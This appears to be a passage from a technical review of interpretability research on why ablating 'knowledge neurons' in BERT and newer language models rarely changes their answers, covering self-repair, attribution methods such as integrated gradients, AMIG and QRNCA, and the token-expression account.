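The next step was to measure how much each later unit contributes to the verdict at each dose. Most of these units are MLP neurons, and the rest are parts of attention heads or combined directions in a layer's weights. Ahmad and colleagues replaced a unit's activation with its value on the partner statement, with the partner's core neuron at the mirrored dose, and recorded how much of the verdict's lead disappeared. They call this quantity $E$. A positive $E$ means that the unit helps the correct verdict, and a negative one that it works against it. Between doses of −1 and +1, they describe each unit with a straight line:

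$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The constant "own" is the unit's contribution when the core is neutral, and $\gamma$ is the strength of its coupling to the core. A unit with a negative $\gamma$ is a counterweight, which contributes more as the core's signal weakens. Relays, which have a positive $\gamma$, pass the core's signal on and contribute less as it weakens. The table applies the line to three neurons in Mistral, with the last three columns calculated from the fitted values of own and $\gamma$.

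| Neuron | Own | $\gamma$ | $E$ at +1 | $E$ at 0 | $E$ at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8773, layer 31 | −0.393 | −0.398 | −0.79 | −0.39 | 0.01 |
| 4907, layer 24 | 0.095 | −0.093 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 5072, layer 24 | 0.070 | 0.042 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

Neuron 8773 fits the argument well. It works against the correct verdict in the intact model and stops doing so as the core's signal reverses. Neuron 4907 is also a counterweight by definition, but it contributes nothing in the intact model and helps once the signal has gone, as a backup would. So a negative $\gamma$ doesn't always mean that a unit opposes the verdict before any ablation. The remaining disagreement with the backup account is over whether the response grows steadily from the start or begins only after some level of damage.

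Of the 81 later units that Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had a slope reliably different from zero. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the threshold for significance. The researchers had chosen the units that most strongly promote or suppress words such as "true", "wrong" or "fake", so the ratio of counterweights to relays describes only these units, not the models as a whole.

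### Evidence for a steady response

Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested them at +½ and −½. The lines explained between 65% (Mistral) and 91% (Llama) of the variance in the new measurements. Beyond −1, the responses flattened and the lines no longer fit.

This is stronger evidence for a smooth response than for a straight line. The test doses lie between the fitted ones, so any gentle curve would predict them fairly well. The researchers report that joining the neighbouring measurements gave about a quarter of the fitted line's squared error. The test also uses averages over hundreds of statements, so a unit that switched on abruptly, but at a different dose for each statement, could still have a smooth average response.

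Evidence from the weights doesn't have this weakness. If the opposition is permanent, it should be visible in an unablated model. Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely the core neuron's value vector aligns with each later unit's input weights, using only the trained parameters. Units with better alignment tended to have larger slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. Alignment doesn't distinguish counterweights from relays, and it predicts a unit's effect in the intact model about as well as it predicts the unit's slope. But it suggests that the coupling is a property of the network rather than something the intervention creates.

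They also returned to the name task in GPT-2 Small, where they treated two of the name mover heads as the core. Seven of the ten later heads they tested followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The copy suppression head in layer 10 had the largest slope, seven times the next largest. The other negative head, in layer 11, had a curved response, but it became nearly straight when the researchers fixed the layer 10 head at its opposite value along with the core. This suggests that much of the core's influence on the layer 11 head passes through the layer 10 head.

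*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows how hard it can be to detect backup heads in the same model while it is intact. The paper ranks heads by the effect of removing them and measures how often one of the eight known backup heads outranks a head that isn't one. In the intact model the figure was 60%, not much better than the 50% expected by chance. When the three main name movers were removed and heads were ranked by how much their effect had grown, it was 94%. A steady response could produce this pattern, as neuron 4907 in Mistral illustrates, but so could a switch. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled out units that are uncoupled from the core in the intact model and become active only under ablation.

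### The disagreement over normalisation

The 4.5% limit that Ahmad and colleagues put on the share of normalisation and the 30% that Rushing and Nanda estimated measure different things, so the two figures need not conflict.

The 30% is a share of what the ablated head had contributed, while the 4.5% is a share of the change in a later unit's contribution. The 4.5% comes from three neurons, one each in Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and for doses down to −1 the share is at most 0.6%. The interventions also differ, because deleting a component usually shortens the residual stream, whereas giving a neuron its value from the opposite statement can shorten or lengthen it. In Gemma and Qwen the stream became longer on true statements as the dose grew more extreme, so normalisation reduced the later units' contributions, but they still increased overall.

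Rescaling also can't turn a harmful contribution into a helpful one, a change that occurred in many of the counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues therefore have good reason to reject normalisation as the cause of their result. They add that the audit does not carry over to deletions, which include zeroing a knowledge neuron. The larger estimate is more relevant to knowledge neurons, although rescaling cannot change which answer ranks first.

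### Single neurons that carry half a verdict

When Ahmad and colleagues set the core neurons to the values they take on the opposite statement (a dose of −1), each model lost more than half of its lead for the correct verdict. The table sums the leads on the true and false statements.

| Model | Core neurons | Layers | Lead before | Lead after | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1 | 18 | 7.78 | 3.67 | 52.7% |
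| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 28, 33 | 9.50 | 4.38 | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 22, 24 | 18.76 | 8.46 | 54.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 19, 20 | 11.59 | 5.03 | 56.6% |

In Llama, one neuron out of about 459,000 accounts for roughly 2 logits per statement, while the whole suppression effect in the Dublin example was 0.70. Part of the difference comes from the intervention, because swapping the neuron to its opposite value moves it twice as far as returning it to neutral. If the loss is proportional to how far the neuron is moved, removing its signal without reversing it would reduce the effect to about 1 logit, which is still a lot for a single neuron. A language model therefore doesn't always spread its computation across so many neurons that no single one matters, and the small effects of knowledge neurons need some other explanation.

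Even so, the swap didn't reverse the average verdict. In Llama, Gemma and Qwen, the correct word kept its lead at −1, and the verdict changed only somewhere between −1 and −3, outside the range of values that the neuron takes on the two statements. As in BERT, a large effect left the answer unchanged because the correct word's lead was bigger than the reduction.

In the models with two core neurons, the two also overlap somewhat. When Ahmad and colleagues changed both neurons, later units responded more than when they changed one, and at low doses the joint response exceeded the sum of the two separate responses. They attribute the excess to the signal that the untouched neuron still carries when they change only the other. The work on degenerate neurons found similar joint effects, but in the model's answer rather than in the response of later units.

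### Why a verdict differs from a recalled fact

A core neuron affects the verdict on hundreds of statements about unrelated subjects, so it cannot be a knowledge neuron that stores one particular fact, such as the capital of Ireland. It more likely passes on the result of a comparison that earlier layers made between the statement and the information stored in the model.

Judging whether a statement is true is also easier to do with a few neurons than recalling a fact. Every true statement leads to the same answer word, whatever its subject, and every false statement leads to another. Recalled facts end in different words, such as Dublin, Shanghai or Asia, so there is no obvious reason for them to share a neuron near the output. The statement also supplies the answer, so the model only has to recognise Dublin, while a query with a blank requires it to produce the word from its whole vocabulary.

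The dose scale also requires two classes. A neuron that helps recall Dublin has no single opposite value, because its activation for Lisbon may differ from its activation for Rome. Ahmad and colleagues extend their equations to more than two classes and find that one replacement value gives each later unit a different dose, depending on what that unit reads from the stream. They have not tested this extension. Apart from the name task in GPT-2 Small, their evidence comes from one kind of question and one position, immediately after the word "Answer:".

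### What a 70% repair would imply

If later layers restore 70% of a lost direct effect, as McGrath and colleagues estimated for the middle layers of Chinchilla, an experimenter sees only the remaining 30%. The direct effect is then $1/0.3 \approx 3.3$ times the observed loss.

In the Dublin example, the observed loss of 0.70 in log-odds would then be what remained of a direct effect of 2.3 after the repair. Without the repair, Dublin would have fallen to 0.13 and Cork would have come first with 0.44. On this assumption, knowledge neurons would matter enough to decide the answer, and compensation would explain why ablating them rarely changes it.

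But the 70% comes from McGrath and colleagues, who ablated whole layers rather than knowledge neurons. They found compensation in middle MLP layers as well as attention layers, but the regression slopes they report are for attention. Rushing and Nanda, who ablated single attention heads, say their data clearly contradict a uniform figure of 70% for later heads.

The core neurons provide the closest direct measurement for MLP neurons, because the researchers disturbed those neurons themselves. In Gemma, after the swap to −1, one later neuron contributed 0.47 logits to the verdict on true statements and 0.61 on false ones, or 17% and 25% of the lead that the swap had removed. In Llama, the contribution of the strongest counterweight changed by less than 0.1 logits, while the swap removed about 2. So compensation for a lost neuron does occur, but the units tested in Llama provided very little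 of it.

Ahmad and colleagues also compared the instruction-tuned models with the pretrained versions behind them, and estimated how much of the lost lead the responding units restored:

| Model | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11–13% | 6–9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22–27% | 9–10% |
| Mistral-7B | 24–25% | 8–11% |

The pretrained versions are the better comparison for BERT and GPT-2, which had no instruction tuning. But these percentages are not on the same scale as the 70%. The figures for the single Gemma neuron count only what it contributes after the swap, not the loss of its earlier opposition of 1.42 logits on true statements. The tests cover only units with a truth-related vocabulary, so they may miss others that compensate. The 6–9% for Gemma is also hard to reconcile with the 17% and 25% for one of its neurons, unless the two estimates cover different units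 or doses.

Taken at face value, a restored share of 27% would mean that the loss without compensation is 1.27 times the observed loss. Dublin would then have fallen to 0.38 without compensation and stayed ahead of Cork at 0.31, so the answer would not have changed. Compensation protected the answer in this example only if the other estimate is right.

### Whether BERT's knowledge neurons are open to repair

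Most knowledge neurons in BERT are near the top, so few later layers can respond to their ablation. For example, the three that Dai and colleagues found for the birthplace of the footballer Cao Yunding are in layers 10 and 11. That leaves at most two layers above any of them, and none above the highest if the numbering starts at 0.

BERT's knowledge neurons have few layers above them, which weakens the case for repair but doesn't rule it out. The strongest counterweights in Qwen and Mistral are both in the last layer, and Qwen's is a neuron only three layers above the later of that model's two core neurons. A single unit can offset part of a signal without many layers of processing, so the position of BERT's knowledge neurons matters less than whether the units above them respond to their output and offset it.

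Compensation would be more likely to extend to small ablations if later units opposed an answer in proportion to its support. A unit that opposed Dublin this way would oppose it less after any loss of support, whether from an attention head or from four MLP neurons. Consistent with this, McGrath and colleagues describe the compensation in Chinchilla as approximately linear. But a linear response can still be small, and the slopes of the 68 coupled units differ by orders of magnitude.

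None of these self-repair studies tested BERT, and its architecture makes the comparison less direct. BERT uses the words on both sides of the blank, while the models in these studies use only the preceding words. BERT also normalises the stream after every attention and MLP layer, and it passes the final vector through one more small non-linear layer before computing the logits. A neuron's contribution is therefore rescaled several times before the output, and even the share of self-repair attributed to normalisation in Pythia may not hold for BERT.

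The way researchers select knowledge neurons is another reason to doubt a 70% repair. Attribution scores already include the response of later layers, so the search favours neurons whose effects survive compensation. The network probably compensates less for losing these neurons than for losing an average component. Compensation may do more to hide other neurons from the search than to preserve the answer when the selected neurons are ablated.

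Amplifying the neurons provides further evidence, because a backup that switches on after a loss should not respond to a gain. Suppose suppression lowers an answer's probability by 29%, from 0.20 to about 0.14, a loss of 0.41 in log-odds. If backups had restored 70% of the original loss, the neurons' direct effect would be about 1.4. Doubling their activations would then add about 1.4 with nothing to offset it and raise the probability to 0.50, an increase of 150%. Dai and colleagues measured an average increase of 31%, about the same size as the fall under suppression. This near-symmetry counts against strong backups that respond only to damage, although doubling a neuron's activation needn't have an equal and opposite effect to zeroing it, and averages over many facts can hide differences between them. Counterweights remain possible because they would push back against a gain as well as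 ease off after a loss.

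## The explanation that attribution picks too few neurons, or the wrong ones

Backups and self-repair both explain how a model could keep its answer after losing the neurons that support it. The search may also have missed most of those neurons. If forty neurons support an answer and the search returns four, or if it returns neurons that support every answer of the same kind, suppressing them would rarely change the model's top answer, even if nothing compensated for the loss.

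### How the thresholds limit the set

Dai and colleagues tuned their second filter to return an average of between 2 and 5 knowledge neurons per fact, so a fact that depends on two neurons and one that depends on fifty can end up with sets of similar size. They concede that if a relation's neurons are spread more widely, controlling the answer requires manipulating more of the top-scoring neurons, and they present their suppression test as a proof of concept.

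How much this limit matters depends on how quickly the scores fall after the highest one. In the earlier Dublin example, suppression reduced a lead of 1.1 logits by 0.70. Suppose the four strongest neurons account for this 0.70, the effects of further neurons add, and each neuron's effect is a fixed fraction of the previous one's. The figures are invented, and the example assumes that a neuron's score is proportional to its effect on the logit.

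| Effect relative to the previous neuron | Neurons above 0.2 times the top score | Logits removed by the top four | Logits removed by all above 0.2 | Neurons needed to remove 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 | 0.70 | 0.70 | No number is enough |
| 90% | 16 | 0.70 | 1.66 | 8 |

In the first case, four neurons pass the first filter, and adding the effects of all the other neurons would bring the total to only 0.80. In the second case, sixteen neurons pass and eight are enough to change the answer, but the second filter cuts the sixteen to about four. Suppressing the four strongest neurons lowers Dublin's probability by 29% in both cases, so we can't tell from this result alone whether the set is too small.

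The first threshold is relative to the highest score, so the search returns neurons even when none of them matters much. It even returns neurons for facts that the model gets wrong. If the model hasn't learned a fact, the neurons that slightly raise the probability of the true answer can hardly be where it stores that fact. Chen, Cao and colleagues don't consider it a problem to find neurons for facts the model gets wrong, because their version of the method uses the true answer whatever the model predicts.

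The original effects do not seem to depend on one particular run. The open-source replication *knowledge neurons*, which used a version of BERT-base that ignores capital letters, found similar effects from suppression and amplification, although suppression affected unrelated facts slightly more. According to its documentation, some of the supposedly unrelated prompts may have expressed the same fact.

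### What the attribution score measures

As printed, the formula for the attribution score varies one neuron at a time. When the experimenter raises a neuron's activation from 0 to its ordinary value $\bar w$, the activation at each step is $\alpha \bar w$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha} P_x(\alpha \bar w) = \bar w\, \frac{\partial P_x(\alpha \bar w)}{\partial w}$$

The right-hand side is the expression that the formula integrates, so

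$$\mathrm{Attr}(w) = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{d\alpha} P_x(\alpha \bar w)\, d\alpha = P_x(\bar w) - P_x(0)$$

The score is the loss from zeroing a single neuron, so the search misses an important neuron if another neuron or a later layer makes up for that loss.

However, the reported running times strongly suggest that Dai and colleagues scaled all the neurons of a layer together, not one at a time as in the printed formula. They report that the search takes 13.3 seconds for a fact with 9 prompts. With 36,864 neurons and 20 steps per neuron, the printed formula would need about 6.6 million runs of BERT, or 500,000 a second, which is far beyond what their hardware could do. Scaling whole layers would need only 2,160 runs for the 12 layers, or about 160 a second. The replication's documentation estimates about a day for the entire dataset, which would require about two million runs a second with the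 printed formula.

Integrated gradients allow this, because they can follow a path through the activations of a hidden layer, as *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) explains. If $\bar{\mathbf w}$ stands for all the activations of one layer at the blank, the scores become

$$\mathrm{Attr}(w_i) = \bar w_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P_x(\alpha \bar{\mathbf w})}{\partial w_i}\, d\alpha, \qquad \sum_i \mathrm{Attr}(w_i) = P_x(\bar{\mathbf w}) - P_x(\mathbf 0)$$

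Together the scores now equal the loss from zeroing the whole layer at that position, and an individual score is a neuron's share of this loss. Suppose two neurons in the same layer raise Dublin's probability from 0.20 to 0.60, and no other neuron in the layer matters. They can do so in three ways:

| How the two neurons work | Score of each, one neuron varied | Score of each, whole layer scaled | Loss when both are zeroed |
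|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Their effects add | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Both are needed | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Whole-layer scaling credits the two neurons even if they can replace each other, so the search could find backups within a layer. But all three cases receive the same scores, and a score no longer predicts the effect of zeroing one neuron.

Neither version detects backups in different layers. While the experimenter scales layer 9, a neuron in layer 10 can still support the answer, so the layer 9 neuron still scores zero. Compensation by later layers also lowers the scores in both versions, because those layers can respond throughout the scaling. The weakness remains, but it is probably narrower than the printed formula implies.

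### Neurons and components outside the search

The search covers only MLP neurons at the blank. The MLP layers may process "Ireland" at the position of that word, and attention may then carry the result to the blank. In that case, the search would find neurons that help turn the result into the word "Dublin" but miss the neurons that retrieved the result and the attention heads that carried it. *Knowledge Localization* (2024) presents evidence that attention helps select which knowledge neurons a query uses.

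*Comparative Analysis of Techniques for Locating Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2024) looked at the remaining positions, averaging attribution scores over 500 prompts separately for the words of the subject, the words after it and the last word. It compared these scores with causal tracing, which corrupts the prompt and then restores part of the model's internal state to see whether the answer recovers. Edits at places chosen by causal tracing were generally more successful and carried over better to related questions, but those at places chosen by integrated gradients left unrelated knowledge more intact. However, causal tracing restored ten MLP layers at a time, so it can detect joint effects that a search for individual neurons would miss.

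The paraphrase filter also discards neurons specific to one wording, on the assumption that they don't express the fact. But *Knowledge Localization* finds that the located neurons depend more on the query than on the fact. If a model recalls Dublin through partly different neurons for "The capital of Ireland is" and "Ireland's capital city is", the filter discards some of the neurons the model uses for each prompt. Suppressing only the shared neurons would then affect the answer to either prompt less than suppressing all the neurons that support that answer.

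Finally, a model may represent a fact as a direction spread over many neurons. Suppose 800 neurons each add 0.005 to Dublin's logit, for a total of 4, while one neuron that promotes city names in general adds 0.05. The threshold is 0.2 times the largest contribution, or 0.01. Only the city-name neuron exceeds it, and suppressing that neuron removes only 0.05 of the 4.05 logits.

Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024) provide some evidence in *Neuron Empirical Gradient* that influence is spread widely across neurons. They studied seven models, from BERT-base to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, on prompts that each model answered correctly. They raised and lowered the activations of randomly chosen neurons in steps of 0.2 and recorded the probability of the correct answer. For changes of up to 2 in either direction, the probability followed nearly a straight line for 92% of the neurons in BERT-base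 and 97% in Llama 2-7B, but only 65% in Qwen2.5-7B. The slope of that line measures how strongly the neuron can influence the answer.

Zhao and colleagues then used estimated slopes to compare all the neurons in a model. When they added up the sizes of the slopes, the total kept rising until they had included every neuron, so no small group had most of the influence. About half of the sampled neurons had positive slopes and half had negative, but a search for high attribution scores selects only neurons that support the answer.

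A neuron with a steep slope can still contribute little in an ordinary run. If its activation is close to zero, zeroing it changes almost nothing. The measurements show that most neurons could influence a factual answer, but not how many normally support it.

### Attribution scores and measured effects

Zhao and colleagues also compared integrated gradients with the slopes they had measured directly, testing 100 neurons on each of 1,000 prompts per model. The table gives the correlations with the measured slopes for integrated gradients and for their own estimate, NeurGrad. NeurGrad takes a single gradient at the ordinary activation and adjusts the gradient's sign according to whether the activation is positive or negative.

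| Model | Integrated gradients | NeurGrad |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| BERT-large | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Llama 2-7B | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.29 | 0.59 |

Integrated gradients correlate fairly well with the measured slopes in BERT and much less well in the newer models. The comparison is not entirely fair, because integrated gradients multiply the slope by the neuron's activation to estimate its contribution, while the measured slope leaves the activation out. Two neurons with the same slope should have different attribution scores if one is more active. The low correlations therefore don't prove that integrated gradients choose the wrong neurons for ablation, but they show that a ranking by attribution differs considerably from a ranking by potential influence.

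*Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2024) presents the third method in this comparison, which scores a neuron by how much its output raises the log-probability of the answer, without ablation. On Llama 2-7B, its scores correlated with the measured slopes at 0.65, and it took 6 seconds per run, compared with 19 for integrated gradients. Yu and Ananiadou report that it outperformed seven other methods on three measures.

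Such a score is close to a direct effect, so it can still identify a neuron whose effect is compensated for later. But it can miss neurons that act through other neurons. Yu and Ananiadou therefore search separately for "query" neurons, which activate the "value" neurons that contribute to the answer. If several query neurons can activate the same value neurons, suppressing a few of them might change little. Suppressing the value neurons would better test whether the answer depends on that route.

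Zhao and colleagues tested whether a better ranking of neurons also produces larger effects. On 1,000 factual prompts, they selected the top 1, 4 or 16 neurons by each method in Llama 2-7B and shifted their activations to favour the correct answer. Shifting NeurGrad's neurons raised that answer's probability more than shifting those chosen by integrated gradients or by Yu and Ananiadou's method. Part of the advantage comes from including neurons that work against the answer, which NeurGrad's test shifts downwards. The experiment shows that the choice of neurons matters for raising an answer's probability, but not that suppressing the better-chosen neurons would remove the answer.

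### AMIG and the relevant-to-irrelevant ratio

AMIG, a 2023 method by Chen, Cao and colleagues, changes the starting point of integrated gradients from zero to the activation that a neuron has when a neutral marker replaces one word of the query. It repeats this for each word and adds up the results. The method avoids starting from zero because zero may not mean "no information" in every model. By the derivation above, a score from a path that varies one neuron estimates the loss from resetting that neuron to its starting value. However, Chen, Cao and colleagues test the selected neurons by setting them to zero.

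AMIG also divides each neuron's score by the total for its layer. This makes scores comparable between layers of different overall strength, but a neuron can rank high because it dominates a layer that contributes little to the answer. This is a disadvantage for ablation, because the size of the effect depends on the neuron's undivided contribution.

The evidence that AMIG finds better neurons than the method of Dai and colleagues is that the probability of the intended fact changes more, relative to the change for an unrelated fact. This ratio improved by at most 8% on English facts, but by 84% in m-BERT and 44% in m-GPT on Chinese facts. Chen, Cao and colleagues excluded facts with extremely large changes, reasoning that the model had not mastered them.

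A higher ratio can come from a larger effect on the intended fact or a smaller effect on other facts. Suppose ablating one set of neurons lowers the intended answer's probability by 30% and an unrelated answer's by 10%, while ablating another set lowers them by 6% and 1%. The second set has a ratio of 6 and the first a ratio of 3, even though the second set's effect on the intended answer is a fifth as large. AMIG's ratios are evidence that it selects more specific neurons, but they can't show whether ablating those neurons would change more answers.

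### Query-relevant neurons in Llama 2

Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025) use the same kind of ratio in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, but they also publish the changes used to calculate it. They studied Llama 2-7B on 552 school-exam questions in six subjects and 600 factual questions in six languages. Each question had four options, and the model had to reply with a letter.

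Their method, QRNCA, begins with integrated gradients and then removes neurons that serve many questions at once. It multiplies each neuron's attribution score by

$$\log \frac{\text{number of questions}}{\text{number of questions that select the neuron} + 1}$$

which is close to zero for a neuron that almost every question selects. The method takes the 20 highest-scoring neurons and drops any that occur in more than 30% of the questions' sets. On average this leaves 12.9 neurons for an exam question and 15.2 for a language question, out of about 352,000 in the model.

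The table shows what happened when Chen, Dejl and Toni zeroed the selected neurons. "Related" is the average change in the probability of the correct answer to the question the neurons were selected for, and "unrelated" is the change for questions from other fields. The last column is the share of predictions that switched between right and wrong.

| Questions | Neurons zeroed | Related | Unrelated | Switched |
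|---|---|---|---|---|
| School exams | Random | +0.1% | +0.1% | 0.3% |
| School exams | Most active | −45.4% | −45.1% | 0.1% |
| School exams | Knowledge neurons | −85.7% | −85.3% | 3.8% |
| School exams | Query-relevant | −27.7% | −5.0% | 18.2% |
| Languages | Random | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Languages | Most active | −31.0% | −28.9% | 0.3% |
| Languages | Knowledge neurons | −86.7% | −48.2% | 16.0% |
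| Languages | Query-relevant | −56.2% | +1.6% | 24.8% |

The exam questions give the clearest evidence so far that attribution can pick the wrong neurons. Zeroing the knowledge neurons, found by an adapted version of the original method, reduced the correct letter's probability by 86% but changed only 3.8% of the predictions. Zeroing the query-relevant neurons reduced that probability by only 28% but changed 18.2% of the predictions.

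The multiple-choice format probably accounts for this difference. Every correct answer is one of four letters, so integrated gradients give high scores to neurons that raise the probability of all four. Suppressing these neurons lowers the four probabilities together and hardly changes their ranking. Among the neurons they discarded, Chen, Dejl and Toni found some that promote option letters and others that promote punctuation, the names of months or words such as "and". Most of these are in the top layer.

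The amplification results support this reading. Doubling the knowledge neurons raised the correct letter's probability by 932% on the exam questions and by 922% on unrelated ones. A probability can only grow that much if it starts below 0.1. Since the neurons also helped on questions they had not been selected for, the added probability was probably taken from words and symbols other than the option letters.

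Each filtering step made suppression more specific but reduced its effect on probability. On the exam questions, the average loss in probability was 83% when the method ranked neurons by attribution alone, 59% when it also reduced the scores of frequently selected neurons, and 28% when it removed the most common ones. The loss on unrelated questions fell faster, from 74% to 34% and then 5%. So with stricter selection, a larger share of the effect falls on the choice between answers.

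The ratio alone does not show this pattern. Amplifying random neurons on the language questions gave a ratio of 2.0, because the probabilities rose by 0.08% on related questions and 0.04% on unrelated ones. Suppressing the knowledge neurons on the exam questions gave a ratio of 1.0 despite an 86% loss in probability. Amplifying query-relevant neurons on the language questions gave the highest ratio, 41.2, in large part because the probabilities on unrelated questions changed by only 6.9%.

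A small, well-chosen set of neurons can therefore have a sizeable effect on the answers of a 7-billion-parameter model, although at least three quarters of the predictions did not switch after suppression. The questions also offer only four options, all printed in the prompt, so these rates don't apply directly to BERT, which chooses from its whole vocabulary. Chen, Dejl and Toni tested the neurons on the same questions they had used to find them, as in the original experiment on BERT.

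### Better selection or more neurons

Some evidence suggests that erasing larger sets of neurons also changes more of BERT's answers. According to a forum post about the work of Dai and colleagues, erasing the 5 to 30 neurons that encode a relation makes the model lose roughly 40% to 60% of the relation's facts. The paper reports only perplexities for this kind of erasure, using 20 neurons per relation, so the post may describe an earlier version of the paper. In newer models, erasing the first hundred neurons barely changed accuracy. Accuracy collapsed when more were erased, but by then the models were also losing unrelated abilities.

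Random neurons are the usual control in these experiments, and ablating them did much less damage than ablating the selected ones in most cases. But random sets are a weak comparison, because about half of their neurons may support the answer and half oppose it. If each neuron shifts the answer by an amount $e$ in a random direction, zeroing $N$ of them typically shifts it by about $e\sqrt{N}$, while zeroing $N$ neurons that all support the answer shifts it by $eN$. For 4,096 neurons, these shifts are $64e$ and $4{,}096e$, even though the individual neurons are equally strong.

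Zhao and colleagues showed how much the direction of each neuron's change matters. They changed between 1 and 4,096 random neurons in BERT-base and Llama 2-7B by up to 0.5, raising those that support the answer and lowering those that oppose it. The change in probability grew with the number of neurons. Even with 4,096 neurons, the sum of the estimates for individual neurons predicted the change well, with a correlation of at least 0.7. In Llama 2-7B, the changes became significant only above 1,024 neurons.

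A large effect from many neurons therefore doesn't show that attribution has found the ones that hold the fact. Almost any large enough group of neurons could produce a noticeable change if they all acted in the same direction. A stricter control would compare the selected neurons with others that also support the answer but scored too low for selection, or with neurons selected for a different fact that has the same answer.

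A few well-chosen neurons can be enough to change an answer if the experimenter does more than switch them off. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, a forum post on experiments with Gemma-2-2B, ranks neurons by multiplying the gradient by the difference between their activations on two prompts. Adding a scaled version of that difference to the selected neurons moved the model from one prompt's answer towards the other's, and crossed the decision boundary in 75% of runs. In the late layers, as few as five neurons sufficed. The author calls the work exploratory and is unsure how far it generalises, though the effects passed checks with random neurons. This intervention also adds a signal for the new answer, so it can work even if support for the old answer remains. Zeroing five neurons only removes any support they gave the old answer, and the remaining support can be enough to preserve it.

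## The explanation that the neurons do not store the fact

The first three explanations mostly assume that MLP neurons store the fact, and that the experimenter removed too little of it or something else made up for the loss. Niu and colleagues argue that the neurons do not store the fact. In their view, knowledge neurons only make certain words more probable in certain contexts, and the rest of the model determines the answer.

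### Neurons for grammatical number

Their main evidence is that the search for knowledge neurons also works on grammar. From 1,000 BLiMP sentences containing "this", "that", "these" or "those", they took 283 different pairs of determiner and noun, such as "those horses". They put each pair into all 1,000 sentences and ran the search with the determiner as the answer. Each pair thus stood in for a fact, with the sentences as its paraphrases.

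Neuron 1094 in layer 9 of BERT appeared for every pair with "these" or "those" and for none with "this" or "that". Neuron 2096 in layer 10 appeared only for singular pairs, and less consistently. The main text reports it for 93% of the pairs with "this" and 75% of those with "that", while the appendix gives 88% and 81%. Niu and colleagues suspect that BERT recognises plurals more easily because its tokeniser often splits off the plural ending.

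Niu and colleagues used some judgement in choosing the singular neuron. Neuron 1835 in layer 11 appeared for 92% of the pairs with "this" and 90% of those with "that", but it also appeared with high scores for 3% of the pairs with "these". They left it out because suppressing it did not separate singular words from plural ones.

To compare grammar with facts, they used three measures of how consistently the search returns the same neurons. One is the number of neurons that pass when 70% of the prompts must share them. Another is the share that the search has to require in order to end up with 2 to 5 neurons. For the third, they scale each prompt's attribution scores to a vector of length 1, place the $n$ vectors side by side in a matrix, and compute

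$$R_1^2 = \frac{\sigma_1^2 - 1}{n - 1}$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the matrix's largest singular value. The result is 1 if all prompts have the same pattern of scores and 0 if the patterns have nothing in common. If every two patterns had the same cosine similarity, $R_1^2$ would equal it.

The table gives the lowest and highest values across the sets of agreement sentences and across 34 factual relations.

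| Measure | BERT, grammar | BERT, facts | GPT-2, grammar | GPT-2, facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons at 70% | 1.86–9.79 | 0.17–28.99 | 0.06–1.32 | 1.54–42.13 |
| Final share required | 0.62–0.78 | 0.52–0.96 | 0.45–0.62 | 0.65–0.95 |
| $R_1^2$ | 0.55–0.67 | 0.21–0.87 | 0.15–0.24 | 0.27–0.76 |

In BERT, the grammatical scores fall well inside the factual range, as Niu and colleagues report, and the two kinds of neuron occupy the same top layers. But in GPT-2, every grammatical set scores below every factual relation on all three measures, so the similarity between grammar and facts does not hold there for determiners and nouns. Some of the published figures are probably listed beside the wrong relations, although this would not affect the ranges. The neuron counts for BERT and GPT-2 are sorted as text (1.512, 10.462, 14.862 and so on up to 2.008), while the relations beside them are sorted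 by their code.

### Patterns of token expression

Suppressing the plural neuron also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can describe a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but usually describes a plural one. The probabilities of other words that don't mark number, such as "any", "all" and "unified", shifted less, again in line with the nouns they usually accompany. If the neuron applied the rule of agreement, suppressing it should not affect these words. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP neurons hold "token expression patterns", which linguists can often interpret but which reflect how often words occur together.

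But BERT is trained to assign accurate probabilities to words, not to follow grammatical rules. If the noun after the blank is plural, "scattered" is more likely, so raising its probability improves the prediction. A neuron that perfectly detected whether the noun was singular or plural could have the same effect, so the effect on "scattered" doesn't show that the neuron relies only on superficial cues.

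The following example, with invented numbers, shows how a model could answer correctly from such patterns even if no single neuron or set of neurons stores the whole fact.

| Pattern | Dublin | Cork | London |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ireland" favours Irish places | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| "Capital" favours capital cities | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total logit | 6 | 3 | 3 |

Neither pattern stores the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland, but their sum makes Dublin the most likely answer, with a probability of 0.91. Halving the "capital" pattern lowers that probability only to 0.79. On this account, ablation should have small effects because the answer depends on several patterns and each neuron carries only part of one.

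General patterns can't explain every fact, though. No combination of "footballer", "born in" and "Chinese city" identifies Shanghai as Cao Yunding's birthplace. Unless his name gives a hint, some weights must connect it with Shanghai, and a pattern this specific is hard to distinguish from the fact.

Results from ROME, a method that edits a whole MLP weight matrix, also support the token-expression account. After an edit to GPT-2 XL that made a lawyer, rather than a dentist, the person who treats a toothache, the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". After another that moved Canada's capital to Rome, it still completed "Rome is the capital of" with Italy. The edits succeeded in at least 96% of cases on fields of work and on the two one-to-one relations, such as countries and capitals, but Niu and colleagues found that they carried over to reversed questions and synonyms much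 less often.

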